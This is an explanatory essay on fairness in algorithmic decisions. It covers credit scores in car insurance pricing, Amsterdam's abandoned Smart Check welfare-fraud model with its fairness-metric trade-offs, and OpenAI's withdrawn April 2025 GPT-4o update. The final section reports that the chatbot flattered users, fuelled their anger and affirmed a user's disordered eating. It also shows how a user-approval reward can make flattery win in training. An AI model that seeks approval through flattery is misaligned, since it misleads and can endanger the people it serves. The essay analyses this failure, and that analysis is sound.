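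LendingTree changed only the driver's credit, so its figure measures how much credit alone affects the price. Real customers with good and poor credit also differ in their cars, driving records and shopping habits. Insurify found a 20% price gap between these groups even in California, where insurers are not allowed to use credit history, so part of the gap elsewhere probably has other causes.

In most states, drivers with perfect records and poor credit pay more than drivers with a drunk-driving conviction, according to the Consumer Federation of America (2023). This difference could be actuarially correct, but outsiders have no recent data to check it. A 68% surcharge for poor credit is similar in size to the differences in claims that the FTC measured between the lowest and highest tenths of credit scores, although those tenths do not match the categories "poor" and "good". However, the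 FTC's claims data come from 2000 and 2001, and NerdWallet still describes the agency's 2007 study as the latest data available.

### Race and the price of a proxy

The FTC found large racial differences in scores. Among African Americans, 26% were in the lowest-scoring tenth of customers and 3% were in the highest. For Hispanics the figures were 19% and 5%, while non-Hispanic whites and Asians were spread fairly evenly across the score range. Adding scores to a model of claims raised the average predicted cost of claims by 10% for African Americans and 4.2% for Hispanics. It lowered the average by 1.6% for non-Hispanic whites and 4.9% for Asians.

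A gap like this could arise even if scores predicted claims equally well among people of the same race. It could also arise because the score acts as a proxy for race. If racial groups differ in average claims for a reason missing from the insurer's data, such as where they drive, a model without race will attribute some of that difference to variables correlated with race, including the credit score.

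The actuary Mathias Lindholm and three co-authors worked out how to separate the two effects. *Discrimination-insensitive pricing* (2026) credits them with the first mathematical definition of direct and indirect discrimination in insurance prices. Lindholm, Richman and colleagues restated the method in *A multi-task network approach for calculating discrimination-free insurance prices* (2022), which distinguishes three prices. Let Y be the cost of a customer's claims, X the facts an insurer may use, and D the protected characteristic.

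The *best-estimate price* uses everything:

μ(X, D) = E[Y | X, D]

This is the average cost of customers with the same X and the same D. It is the most accurate of the three, but it discriminates directly wherever D affects the price.

The *unawareness price* leaves D out:

μ(X) = E[Y | X] = Σ μ(X, d) × P(d | X), summed over every group d

On the right-hand side, P(d | X) is the probability that a customer with facts X belongs to group d. The insurer never asks about the group, but X acts as a proxy for it, because the price is still an average of the groups' costs, weighted by these probabilities.

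The *discrimination-free price* replaces those weights with ones that are the same for everybody:

μ*(X) = Σ μ(X, d) × P*(d), summed over every group d

The natural choice for P*(d) is each group's share of all customers. X can then affect the price through its own relationship with claims, but not as a proxy for the customer's group.

Consider two equal-sized groups. Drivers in group A cost $400 a year on average and drivers in group B cost $600. The insurer sorts them into a low and a high credit tier, and the tier has no effect of its own on claims. Group B makes up 80% of the low tier and 20% of the high tier. An insurer that leaves out the group charges:

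- low tier: 0.8 × $600 + 0.2 × $400 = $560
- high tier: 0.2 × $600 + 0.8 × $400 = $440

Both prices are accurate in the sense that American regulators usually require. Low-tier drivers cost $560 on average, and an insurer could prove it from its claims. Yet the insurer can use credit only to infer which group a driver probably belongs to. A group A driver in the low tier pays $160 more than her expected cost because most of the people in her tier belong to group B. The corrected price is 0.5 × $400 + 0.5 × $600, or $500 in both tiers.

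The correction does not erase a tier's own effect. Suppose that being in the low tier adds $100 to a driver's expected cost in either group, so that low-tier drivers cost $500 in group A and $700 in group B. The prices become:

| | Low tier | High tier | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| No effect of its own: group left out | $560 | $440 | $120 |
| No effect of its own: corrected | $500 | $500 | $0 |
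| Low tier adds $100: group left out | $660 | $440 | $220 |
| Low tier adds $100: corrected | $600 | $500 | $100 |

In the second case, the correction removes the $120 that came from guessing the group and keeps the $100 that the tier itself predicts. Group B would still pay more on average, $580 against $520, because more of its members are in the low tier. Lindholm and colleagues acknowledge that their definition is narrow and does not address disparate impact, so the term "discrimination-free" overstates what the formula does.

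The FTC had run a similar test on real policies in 2007. It estimated the effect of scores in a model that also included race, ethnicity and neighbourhood income, then predicted claims from that effect without using the customer's race. With this method, scores raised the average predicted cost of African Americans by 8.9% instead of 10%, and of Hispanics by 3.5% instead of 4.2%. On these figures, about a tenth of the increase for African Americans and a sixth of the increase for Hispanics came from scores acting as a proxy. Scores also predicted claims within each racial group, which they could not have done if they were only a proxy for race.

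This is good evidence that real credit scores are not like the useless credit tier in the first example. The evidence on income is weaker. The FTC knew only the median income of each customer's neighbourhood, so it could not tell how far a low score is a proxy for being poor.

The FTC also looked for a less discriminatory alternative, which New York's regulator did not report doing in the Apple Card case. It built its own score from 15 credit variables, then rebuilt it with controls for race, ethnicity and income, and again using only non-Hispanic white customers. The new versions predicted claims about as well as the first, but the racial gaps hardly changed. Another model, which gave less weight to variables with large racial differences, did not solve the problem either. The FTC concluded that no readily available score would both predict claims effectively and narrow the gaps, but it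 did not rule out that someone could construct one.

To apply the correction, an insurer has to calculate μ(X, D), which requires knowing the protected characteristic of its past customers. Insurers do not generally hold data on race. Lindholm and colleagues propose a neural network that can learn from a portfolio in which only some customers have disclosed the characteristic. On synthetic data, it was about as accurate as an ordinary network with complete records, and much more accurate than one trained only on the customers who had disclosed. The insurer would still have to collect this information from some customers, even though it must keep the information out of its prices.

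### Which data people consider fair

Race was only one of the objections to credit scoring. *The Moral Limits of Predictive Practices* (2019), sociologist Barbara Kiviat's study of the policy debate, found that evidence of predictive power did not satisfy policymakers by itself. They also wanted a believable causal story, and they wanted insurers to distinguish people who had behaved irresponsibly from people who had been unlucky. Insurers responded by presenting scores as a sign of personal responsibility.

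Policymakers sought exemptions for "extraordinary life circumstances", such as the death of a spouse or child, according to The Society Pages, a sociology website. They thought a widow should not pay more for insurance because of her low credit score, even if it predicted her claims as well as other people's scores predicted theirs.

Kiviat (2021), in *Which Data Fairly Differentiate?*, then tested whether the public reasons in the same way. The polling firm YouGov surveyed 1,095 American adults for her in February 2019, with weights to make the sample nationally representative. Each respondent considered a car insurer that wanted to predict claims and a lender that wanted to predict missed repayments. For each company, they rated 16 kinds of data on a five-point scale from very unfair to very fair. Respondents were told that, according to the companies' statistical analysis, every kind of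 data helped with the prediction.

Respondents still rejected the use of much of this data. About three-quarters thought it fair for a car insurer to use accident history or speeding tickets, but only 36% thought the same of credit reports or scores. About half accepted data from a device that records hard braking and sharp turns, and roughly 30% accepted a record of where or when a person drives. Grocery purchases, web browsing, social media activity, race and sex had the least support.

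Whether people accepted credit data depended on what it was used for. When the company was a lender, 68% considered credit reports fair to use, while support for speeding tickets fell to 33%. In their written explanations, respondents who approved of a kind of data mostly said it was logically related to the outcome. Those who disapproved most often said it lumped together people who deserved different treatment. One pointed out that both night-shift workers and drug dealers drive late at night.

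The survey is a limited guide to policy because it did not mention that some drivers would pay less, or that using some data might raise prices for racial minorities. People's answers might shift in either direction if they knew this.

Some of the objections rest on a factual mistake. One respondent wrote that missing a card payment does not affect how safely a person drives. That may be true of the respondent, but insurers can show that people who miss payments cost them more on average. The complaint about lumping people together is stronger. A credit file can show that someone fell behind without showing whether the cause was a hospital bill or a spending spree. An insurer can fairly reply that every rating factor groups unlike people, including the accident records that the public accepts. Respondents seemed to tolerate this when the category mostly reflected bad driving, and to resent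 it when the category had little to do with driving. Their objection concerns what people deserve to pay for, so a more accurate score would not answer it.

### The insurers' case and the replies to it

Insurers argue that without credit scores, careful customers pay for costly ones, which economists call a *cross-subsidy*. The purpose of insurance is to share some costs, so drivers who have no accident in a year pay for those who do. A cross-subsidy arises when an insurer charges two customers the same price even though it could have predicted that one would cost more. In a statement quoted in ProgramBusiness' *Congress to Hear FTC Report on Credit-Based Insurance Scores on Friday*, David Snyder of the American Insurance Association said that scores reduce this subsidy and that most consumers therefore pay less.

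The FTC's simulation supports him. Using predicted claims as a stand-in for premiums, the FTC estimated that scores would lower the price for 59% of customers, by a median of 13%, and raise it for 41%, by a median of 16%.

But the simulation only redistributes a fixed total, so some drivers save only because others pay more. Using scores also makes premiums more accurate only on average, because a safe driver with a low score is charged a premium further from the true cost of insuring her. Whether the subsidy is unjust depends on who ought to bear the cost, which cannot be determined from claims data. Legislators who forbid insurers to use race have already accepted that a ban may create a subsidy, and European law also forbids insurers to use sex.

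A second argument is that better prediction could slow *adverse selection*. If insurers charge everyone in a group the same price, customers who know they are risky have a reason to buy more cover, and safe ones have a reason to buy less. Average claims then rise, insurers raise prices, and more safe customers cut back.

The FTC found little sign that credit scores reduce adverse selection. It doubted that drivers know their own risk better than insurers with access to their claims and convictions, and most states require drivers to buy minimum liability cover anyway. Lower-risk drivers in its data did choose less generous policies, as the theory of adverse selection predicts. But the pattern persisted when the FTC took scores into account, so either adverse selection was not the cause or scores did not reduce it.

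The argument is much stronger for a single insurer. If one company gave up scores while its rivals kept them, the rivals could offer its low-risk drivers a lower price and leave it with the drivers who cost more to insure. Progressive won customers this way in the early 1990s by finding drivers whom other companies were overcharging. This is a good reason not to expect insurers to abandon scores voluntarily, but it is not an argument against a ban that binds every insurer in a state, because no rival could then use scores to attract the low-risk drivers.

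Insurers also say that confidence in their predictions lets them cover people they would otherwise turn away. The Hartford and MetLife told the FTC they had done this, but nobody supplied data. One indirect measure is the share of drivers who rely on state-run programmes because no private insurer will take them. That share fell in the late 1990s as scores spread, but it fell in almost the same way in states that did not allow scores.

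Credit scoring may have led some drivers with low scores to go without insurance by raising their prices, though the evidence is weak. Between 1996 and 2003, claims involving uninsured drivers rose relative to injury claims in states that allowed scores, and fell slightly in four states that did not. The FTC advised caution because most of the change came before scores could have affected many premiums, and because the comparison group was small.

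Marc Hyden's *Incoming insurance commissioner endorses premium-raising reforms* (R Street Institute, 2026) applies the insurers' case to Georgia, where the newly elected commissioner, Keisha Waites, wants to ban credit scores and ZIP codes from insurance pricing. Hyden expects a ban to raise premiums for most Georgians and to hurt older people in particular. He quotes an insurance agency's estimate that premiums at some companies in Washington state could have risen by up to 60% without credit scores.

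If the FTC's simulation still holds, Hyden is right that a majority would pay more, but a 60% increase is far from typical, since reversing a 13% reduction takes an increase of about 15%. He also argues that because scores use no personal information about the customer, they are not unfairly discriminatory. That does not follow, because the insurer in the two-group example left out group membership and still charged customers for it.

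### Where states limit the practice

Most states allow credit scoring with conditions. By 2006, 27 had adopted a model law, or very similar rules, forbidding insurers from raising prices or refusing coverage because of credit alone. The model law also requires insurers to tell applicants that they use credit information, give reasons when that information counts against them, recalculate the price after correcting an error in the file, and submit their scoring models to the regulator. Drivers in those states therefore had a right to an explanation that Apple Card customers with low limits lacked.

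A few states go further. The Miami Herald describes these rules for car insurance as of April 2026:

| State | Use of credit history |
|---|---|
| California, Hawaii, Massachusetts | Banned |
| Michigan | Banned for setting rates and for refusing or cancelling cover; allowed for deciding which instalment plans to offer |
| Maryland | Allowed in pricing a new policy; banned for refusing applicants, cancelling, or refusing or raising the price of a renewal |
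| Oregon | Allowed for new customers, with limits on which information counts; banned for cancelling or refusing renewal |
| Utah | Allowed alongside other factors for new policies; banned after 60 days for cancelling or refusing renewal |

Published lists of state bans disagree because some count every restriction as a ban. The NAIC's list from January 2024 names eight states, including Nevada. But Nevada had only stopped insurers from raising existing customers' rates because of changes in their credit reports during the pandemic. Jerry's *Some states are trying to phase out the use of credit-based insurance* gives May 2024 as the end of that rule. Colorado instead requires insurers to test for unfair discrimination.

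In Washington, Commissioner Mike Kreidler tried to impose a three-year ban on credit scoring in 2022. He called scoring an "unfairly discriminatory process" that made people pay more if the pandemic had hurt their finances, according to Policygenius' *Insurance companies just got banned from using credit scores in this state*. He took the phrase from the rating laws but used it in a sense closer to that of Kiviat's respondents. A state court overturned his order before it took effect.

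Legislators can change the test itself. In April 2026, bills to restrict credit scoring in car insurance were pending in Iowa, New York and Pennsylvania. A Texas bill would ban it for car and home policies from January 2028 (Santiago, 2026, *Texas bill would kill credit scores in personal insurance pricing*). The state's insurance department studied six large insurers in 2004 and found that drivers with lower scores cost more in claims, so Texas would be banning a factor that it knows passed the accuracy test.

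## Amsterdam's attempt to build a fair welfare-fraud model

American regulators mostly asked insurers to show that credit scores predicted claims. Amsterdam set a higher standard for Smart Check, a model for screening welfare applications that the city began designing in 2019. The model had to find faulty applications better than caseworkers did and treat different groups of applicants fairly. The city tested for both, found a bias against people with foreign nationalities and corrected it. In a live pilot in 2023, the model was no better than caseworkers and showed new biases, so the city abandoned it. An official advisory council that included welfare recipients had asked the city to stop more than a year earlier, before there were any test results.

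Dutch officials had good reason to be careful. An algorithm the national government used to profile childcare-benefit claimants had contributed to false fraud accusations against nearly 35,000 parents, most of them migrants or the children of migrants. The government resigned over the scandal in 2021. In February 2020, a court in The Hague had also stopped SyRI, an automated system for detecting welfare fraud. According to *Digital welfare fraud detection and the Dutch SyRI judgment* (2025), the court held that the SyRI legislation failed to strike a fair balance between detecting fraud and the right to privacy.

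Outsiders rarely learn how such systems behave in use, and *Applied and Filtered* (2026), an audit of a public employment agency, notes that evidence is still scarce. Smart Check is an exception because the city gave the system's code and documents to the investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports. Privacy law prevented the city from sharing applicants' records, so the city ran the journalists' tests on the real data and sent back totals for each group. Lighthouse had to trust those totals, and the city could not exactly reproduce some of its own earlier results. Even so, far more is known about Smart Check than about the Apple Card's credit model.

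### How the model chose whom to investigate

A caseworker in Amsterdam reviews every welfare application and refers suspicious ones to investigators, who can request bank records, summon applicants to meetings and visit their homes. Applicants may wait for money they need during an investigation. More than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing, according to figures from Harry Bodaar, a city welfare policy adviser, in Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). In those cases, Bodaar said, the city may have "wrongly harassed people".

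The city wanted Smart Check to take over the caseworker's first screening. The city hoped to investigate fewer applicants and find problems with a larger share of those it did. It projected savings of €2.4 million a year and expected to keep up to 125 people out of debt collection, because people who receive benefits they aren't entitled to may have to repay them.

The model used 15 features of each application, including the applicant's assets, previous benefits and number of registered addresses. The designers left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid proxies for them, such as postcodes. They chose an *explainable boosting machine*, a type of model that calculates each feature's contribution separately and adds them up, so an employee can see which features raised an applicant's score. The model flagged any application that scored above 0.56.

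Employees reviewed each flagged application before it could be rejected. According to *Researchworthiness*, the city's public description of the model in its Algorithm Register, an enforcement employee first checked whether the application deserved an investigation. If it did, a colleague investigated it, and someone from another department made the final decision.

The model learned from 3,400 past investigations, each labelled by whether the case had been "investigation-worthy". The city admitted that these labels were open to interpretation. If investigators had been quicker to find fault with migrants, the model could learn to do the same. A test that relied on similar judgements might then miss the bias, because it would count some wrong flags as correct.

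The training cases also differed from ordinary applications. More than half had the label, whereas caseworkers had flagged only about 7% of people on or applying for welfare.

### Opposite verdicts on the first model

Amsterdam defined fairness as an equal false positive share, meaning that the model should wrongly flag the same percentage of all people in each group. It chose this measure because unwarranted investigations harm the people investigated. It rejected the false discovery rate, the share of flags that are wrong, as too narrowly focused on efficiency.

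To test the first version, the city ran it on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Experts then re-investigated the flagged cases, with no consequences for the applicants. The model was nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one. It was also 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women.

Lighthouse published these figures for applicants with and without Dutch nationality:

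| First model | Non-Dutch | Dutch | Which group fares worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of applicants flagged | 53.04% | 34.58% | Non-Dutch |
| False positive share | 17.68% | 13.70% | Non-Dutch |
| False positive rate | 43.88% | 25.86% | Non-Dutch |
| False discovery rate | 33.33% | 39.60% | Dutch |

The model flagged 44% of non-Dutch applicants whose applications were in order, compared with 26% of the equivalent Dutch applicants, which a critic could cite as evidence of bias. However, a flag on a Dutch applicant was more likely to be wrong, so a defender could reply that the model was, if anything, too suspicious of the Dutch.

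The two measures matter to different people. *Algorithmic Fairness and Statistical Discrimination* (2022) makes this point about hiring, where a qualified applicant cares about her chance of getting the job and the employer cares about how many of its hires are qualified. Likewise, an honest welfare applicant cares how likely the model is to flag her, while an investigator cares how likely a flagged file is to contain a problem.

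### Why the measures conflict

This conflict became famous through COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. In 2016, the news organisation ProPublica reported that among defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS rated black defendants high-risk nearly twice as often as white defendants. Northpointe, the tool's developer, replied that a high-risk rating was equally likely to be correct for both groups.

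Chouldechova's *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (2017) showed that these two findings were connected. In her data from Broward County, Florida, 51% of black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended. Given that difference, a tool whose high-risk ratings were equally reliable for both groups could not also have the same error rates for both.

Her proof is short. Let *p* be the *base rate* of a group, which in Amsterdam is the share of its applications that deserve investigation. The *true positive rate* (TPR) is the share of those applications that the model flags, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share it flags of the rest. As shares of the whole group, the model's flags are therefore:

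- correct flags: p × TPR
- wrong flags: (1 − p) × FPR

With FDR for the false discovery rate, the number of wrong flags for each correct one is:

FDR / (1 − FDR) = [(1 − p) × FPR] / [p × TPR]

Rearranging gives Chouldechova's identity, which she writes with the complements of the FDR and TPR:

FPR = [p / (1 − p)] × [FDR / (1 − FDR)] × TPR

Lighthouse's figures are enough to check this. The model wrongly flagged 17.68% of all non-Dutch applicants, which was 43.88% of those with correct applications. Correct applications were therefore 17.68 / 43.88, or 40.3%, of the group, so the base rate *p* was 59.7%. The model correctly flagged 35.36% of the group (all flags minus wrong flags), which gives a TPR of 35.36 / 59.7, or 59.2%. The same steps for Dutch applicants give a base rate of 47.0% and a TPR of 44.4%.

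| | p / (1 − p) | FDR / (1 − FDR) | TPR | Product | Published FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-Dutch | 1.482 | 0.500 | 0.592 | 43.9% | 43.88% |
| Dutch | 0.888 | 0.656 | 0.444 | 25.9% | 25.86% |

The products have to match because the identity only rearranges the definitions, so the check confirms only that the published figures are consistent with one another. The base rates are the shares of applications in the city's data that people judged worth investigating, not rates of fraud, and those judgements could be biased.

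Suppose the city had insisted on the same FDR and the same TPR for both groups. Only the first factor in the identity would then differ, so the non-Dutch FPR would have to be 1.482 / 0.888, or 1.67 times, the Dutch one. If, in each group, a third of flags were wrong and the model found half of all faulty applications, it would flag 37% of non-Dutch applicants with correct applications and 22% of Dutch applicants with correct applications.

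The impossibility result proves that if two groups have different base rates, a model that flags some people correctly and others wrongly cannot have exactly the same false discovery rate, false positive rate and true positive rate in both groups, though any two of these rates can be equal.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar theorem for scores that express a probability. They required a given score to mean the same thing in both groups. They also required the groups to have equal average scores among people who have the predicted trait, and equal average scores among people who don't. A method can meet all of these conditions only if it predicts perfectly or the groups have equal base rates. They stress that this holds for any way of producing the scores, including human judgement. Chouldechova's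 identity is just as general, since it involves only counts of flags, so it also applied to Amsterdam's caseworkers.

The identity also shows a limit of Amsterdam's own fairness target. Suppose the city had lowered the non-Dutch false positive share to the Dutch level of 13.70% and base rates had stayed the same. The city would have met its target, but the model would still have flagged 34% (13.70 / 40.3) of non-Dutch applicants with correct applications, against 26% of the equivalent Dutch applicants. Honest applicants would have been about a third more likely to face an investigation if they were non-Dutch. Laws that require bias tests without specifying the measure therefore leave much undecided.

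### Reweighting the training data

The team knew the city would cancel the project if the team could not correct the bias. They used *reweighting*, which makes some past cases count more than others when the model learns. Among investigation-worthy cases, they gave more weight to people with Western nationalities and less to people with non-Western ones. They did the opposite among the remaining cases.

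As a simplified example, suppose the training data contain 100 people from each group, with 60 non-Western and 40 Western people labelled investigation-worthy. The team could count each of the 60 as 50/60 of a case and each of the 40 as 50/40, then adjust the weights of the remaining people so that each group still adds up to 100. Half of each group then counts as investigation-worthy. A feature that helped predict the label only because it is more common among non-Western applicants becomes less useful, so the model relies on it less.

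In the city's tests, reweighting made the false positive shares for Western and non-Western applicants almost equal, as intended. The team did not try to correct any other bias, and the gap between full-time parents and other applicants grew. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who informally advised the city, warned in a letter that a model balanced on one characteristic could still be unfair to people with a combination of characteristics, such as migrant women or migrant women in certain postcodes, and that such biases would be hard to detect. He was right that the number of combinations grows quickly, and with only 3,400 training cases, many combinations would include too few people to test.

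Reweighting also narrowed the gap in false positive rates between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants but widened the gap in false discovery rates. Lighthouse calls this kind of trade-off "mathematically guaranteed" when base rates differ, and writes that reducing bias by one definition always increases it by another, which the impossibility result does not show. The result rules out perfect equality on all three measures, but a model that is far from equal on several of them can often improve on more than one at once.

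Amsterdam's first model provides a counterexample. Imagine that the city had picked one in six of the flags on non-Dutch applicants at random and cancelled them:

| Gap between non-Dutch and Dutch applicants | First model | After cancelling one in six non-Dutch flags |
|---|---|---|
| Share flagged | 18.5 points | 9.6 points |
| False positive share | 4.0 points | 1.0 point |
| False positive rate | 18.0 points | 10.7 points |
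| False discovery rate | 6.3 points | 6.3 points |

Three gaps shrink and the other stays the same, because random cancellation removes correct and wrong flags in equal proportion. This would have been a bad policy because it would treat applicants differently by nationality and miss more faulty applications, leaving a larger share of errors among the unflagged non-Dutch applications. But it shows that the trade-off Lighthouse describes is not mathematically necessary. Better prediction can avoid even these drawbacks, since a perfect model would have no gap in any error rate.

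Other researchers have sought practical ways around the conflict. In *Pushing the limits of fairness impossibility*, Hsu, Nandy and colleagues (2022) adjusted the outputs of finished models and improved three conflicting measures at once with little loss of performance. In *The Possibility of Fairness*, Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023) argue that practitioners rarely need exact equality. Using five real datasets, they found many models that satisfied several supposedly incompatible measures within a small margin, even when base rates differed moderately. This is compatible with Kleinberg and colleagues' theorem that the closer a method comes to satisfying all three conditions, the closer the data must be to one of the two exceptions.

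Bell and colleagues also found that it was often easier to satisfy several measures when an organisation could select only a few people. Amsterdam's base rates suggest why. If, in each group, the model found just 10% of faulty applications and a third of its flags were wrong, the false positive rates would be 7.4% for non-Dutch applicants and 4.4% for Dutch ones. That gap of three percentage points might pass a test that allows a difference of five, but an honest non-Dutch applicant would still be 1.67 times as likely to be flagged as an honest Dutch one. Whether the measures still conflict in practice therefore depends partly on whether the test uses the difference between the two rates or their ratio.

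### The pilot

In the city's internal tests, the reweighted model was 20% more accurate than caseworkers. According to the public register, it also treated groups more equally on almost all sensitive characteristics. The city's data protection officer, the Amsterdam Personal Data Commission and the consulting firm Deloitte had all approved the project. Smart Check screened nearly 1,600 applications in a live pilot, which ran from June to August 2023 according to Lighthouse and from April to July according to the register.

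The model failed on both of the city's criteria. It led to more investigations, although the city had built it to reduce them, and those investigations were barely more likely to find a problem than before. It was also 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch applicants. The first model had been biased against men and non-Dutch applicants.

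The makeup of the training data plausibly explains the rise in investigations. More than half of the cases in it warranted investigation. A model trained on such data will tend to score ordinary applicants too high, because far fewer of them warrant investigation, and a cut-off of 0.56 would then flag too many. Lighthouse believes the city could easily have fixed this by raising the cut-off.

The new biases are harder to explain. Applicants in 2023 may have differed from those in the training data, the reweighting may have gone too far for them, or chance may have played a part. If the model wrongly flagged about 10% of 800 women and 800 men, a 22% difference would amount to about two percentage points, which could easily arise by chance. At about 30%, the difference would be about six points, and chance would be an unlikely explanation. In either case, the city could no longer claim that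 its tests had shown the model to be fair. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, acknowledged that the city could not "definitely" say the model was not discriminating.

De Koning and others on the team wanted about 12 more months to improve the model. Instead, Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official responsible for social affairs, told the city council in November 2023 that he had stopped the pilot. He later said he would have found it very difficult to justify an algorithm with "enormous bias". The city estimated it had spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

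### The objection to the project itself

The city's Participation Council opposed Smart Check before the pilot produced any results. The council was a 15-member advisory body that included benefit recipients and advocates. City employees presented the plan to it in autumn 2021 and met with it twice more. In response to its comments, they removed several variables, including age. But in March 2022, two months before the city analysed the first model, the council wrote that the experiment "affects the fundamental rights of citizens and should be discontinued". It also called the algorithm disproportionate, since only about 3% of welfare applications were fraudulent.

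Anke van der Vliet, a council member who had campaigned for welfare recipients since the 1970s, said members distrusted the plan from the start and wanted to know whether it would benefit them. She opposed the pilot partly because the computer system might discriminate. She and other advocates also thought the city was working on the wrong problem. They were more concerned about benefits that lagged behind the cost of living, constant demands for paperwork, and the city's distrust of recipients. Henk Kroon of the Amsterdam Welfare Association feared errors would become harder to correct because officials could "hide themselves behind digital walls".

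De Zwart made a more basic objection, questioning whether a government may use data about people's past behaviour to judge future behaviour that it cannot predict. In his view, the city had used every recommended tool for responsible AI on "something that is fundamentally a bad idea".

The officials answered some of these objections. Bodaar pointed out that the city had visited every applicant at home until 2007, and said it now wanted to check only people who really needed it. In the public register, the city argued that Smart Check would be more proportionate than the existing process because better predictions meant fewer unnecessary investigations. It also listed the human checks that followed each flag. De Koning doubted that anything would have persuaded the whole council. He said there was "too much emotion" in the group and that its members feared another scandal.

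De Koning may have been right about the council's mood, but its members had reasons that he did not address. Fear of another scandal was also reasonable in a country where false fraud accusations had recently driven families into debt. In openresearch.amsterdam's *Guidelines for citizen participation on AI*, the city later cited the council's "valuable input" on Smart Check as an example of such participation, without mentioning that the council had asked the city to stop.

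### Whether a successful pilot would have answered the council

A successful model would have largely answered the complaint about unnecessary investigations. At the caseworkers' rate, about 70 of every 1,000 people would be flagged, and investigators would find nothing wrong with more than 35 of them. If a better model flagged 50 people, 35 of them correctly, only 15 would be investigated unnecessarily. The council's 3% figure is also a weaker argument than it appears, because it counts only fraud, while the city was looking for any serious problem with an application, including honest mistakes that could leave someone in debt. And caseworkers already examined every application, so the model would not have extended screening to anyone new.

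A good result would have done less to ease the worry about discrimination. The city would have shown equal false positive shares only for the groups it chose to compare. It did not compare parents with other applicants, and de Zwart's combinations would have remained largely untested. Equal shares also would not have given honest applicants from each group the same chance of avoiding an investigation.

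The objection about fundamental rights depends only partly on how well the model performs. The SyRI court weighed the interest in detecting fraud against the right to privacy, and a model that found more problems with fewer investigations would have strengthened the city's case. No court ruled on Smart Check, so it is unclear whether this would have been enough. Some critics would reject the practice however well it worked. Amnesty International wants a ban on government risk-profiling algorithms and wants public bodies to stop using them even before a ban takes effect (van Trigt, 2026).

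Even a successful pilot would not have shown how the city should spend its money. De Zwart asked why the city did not build an algorithm to find people who were entitled to welfare but had not applied. Such an algorithm could have used some of the same skills and data for a purpose that recipients might have welcomed. Elisabeth IJmker, an elected city councillor, asked whether the money could have paid for more personal contact with residents.

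Even a successful pilot would not have shown whether Amsterdam's voters wanted Smart Check to profile people, or settled who was entitled to decide. The Participation Council could advise but had no veto, which is defensible because people cannot normally forbid a public body to check them. That makes it more important for elected representatives to decide openly. Yet the city told its elected council about Smart Check only in March 2023, the month it had planned to start the pilot. IJmker felt that the council was "being informed" rather than asked to vote. She thought the many technical procedures had obscured political questions such as when profiling is justified.

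The process that Smart Check would have replaced was also biased. The city's analysis found that caseworkers wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often than men and non-Dutch nationals, as the model did in the pilot. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, objected that stopping the project meant deciding to return to a biased process. Van der Vliet agreed that the existing system discriminated and said that her group had always said so.

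Human enforcement may be biased elsewhere in the Netherlands too. Hart van Nederland's *Mogelijke discriminatie bij UWV* (2026) describes media reports that UWV, a national benefits agency, fined people with bicultural surnames more often and more heavily. UWV apologised for discriminatory remarks by some employees but said the analysis behind the reports did not yet support any conclusions.

The comparison with caseworkers is the best argument against abandoning Smart Check. It would have supported deploying the model more strongly if the model had shown less bias than caseworkers in the pilot. The city could not compare the two for that period because Smart Check had replaced the caseworkers' screening. The city promised a report on human bias in its welfare process, but by June 2025 had postponed it several times.

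## The ChatGPT update that passed its tests and was withdrawn

Amsterdam tried Smart Check on live applications and stopped after poor results. In April 2025, OpenAI tried an update to its chatbot, ChatGPT, on a small number of users, who seemed to like it. The company then released the update to everyone, but began withdrawing it three days later because the chatbot flattered people and agreed with them too readily.

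The update changed GPT-4o, ChatGPT's default model at the time. Researchers call excessive flattery or agreement *sycophancy*. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the updated model validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* repeats an example from Bloomberg in which a user pretending to have an eating disorder described embracing hunger pangs and dizziness, and asked for affirmations. ChatGPT's reply included the line "I celebrate the clean burn of hunger; it forges me anew".

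### What OpenAI changed and what it tested

OpenAI first trains a chat model on example answers written by people or other models. It then uses *reinforcement learning*, in which the model writes answers to a prompt, OpenAI scores them with several *reward signals*, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The signals measure, for example, whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. The model's behaviour depends on how much weight OpenAI gives each signal.

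The April update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including better use of memory and fresher data. It also added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes these changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. The company called this an early assessment and gave no figures for how much each change contributed.

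Before the launch, OpenAI ran *offline evaluations*, which are fixed sets of prompts that test personality and abilities such as maths and coding. It also ran an *A/B test*, in which it gave the new model to a small group of users and compared their ratings and usage with those of other users. The offline results generally looked good, and so did the A/B test. The safety evaluations that could block a launch dealt mostly with direct harm by malicious users.

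The only warning came from OpenAI's expert testers, who spend time talking to each new model. Some said this update's behaviour "felt" slightly off, and others worried about its tone and style, but nobody explicitly reported sycophancy. OpenAI had to choose between these impressions and the good test results, and it launched the update because the trial users had responded well. It later described the decision as "the wrong call".

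None of the launch tests measured sycophancy, although the Model Spec, OpenAI's published description of how its models should behave, explicitly discourages it. Unlike the exam formula, which did what Ofqual had specified, the GPT-4o update violated OpenAI's own specification.

### How a reward for approval can produce flattery

Suppose a user asks about a weak business plan, and the model can give a candid answer or a flattering one. The main reward signal slightly favours the candid answer, but more users click thumbs-up on the flattering one. The total reward is a weighted average of the main signal and the thumbs-up signal.

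| | Candid answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| Main reward signal | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| Share of users who click thumbs-up | 0.60 | 0.75 |
| Total reward if thumbs count for 10% | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| Total reward if thumbs count for 40% | 0.72 | 0.75 |
| Share of users glad of the answer a month later | 70% | 40% |

Training favours the candid answer when thumbs count for 10% and the flattering one when they count for 40%, even though neither answer has changed. As the model gives more flattering answers, the share of thumbs-up rises from 60% towards 75%. An A/B test that counts thumbs-up would show this as an improvement, because it measures the same thing that training rewarded.

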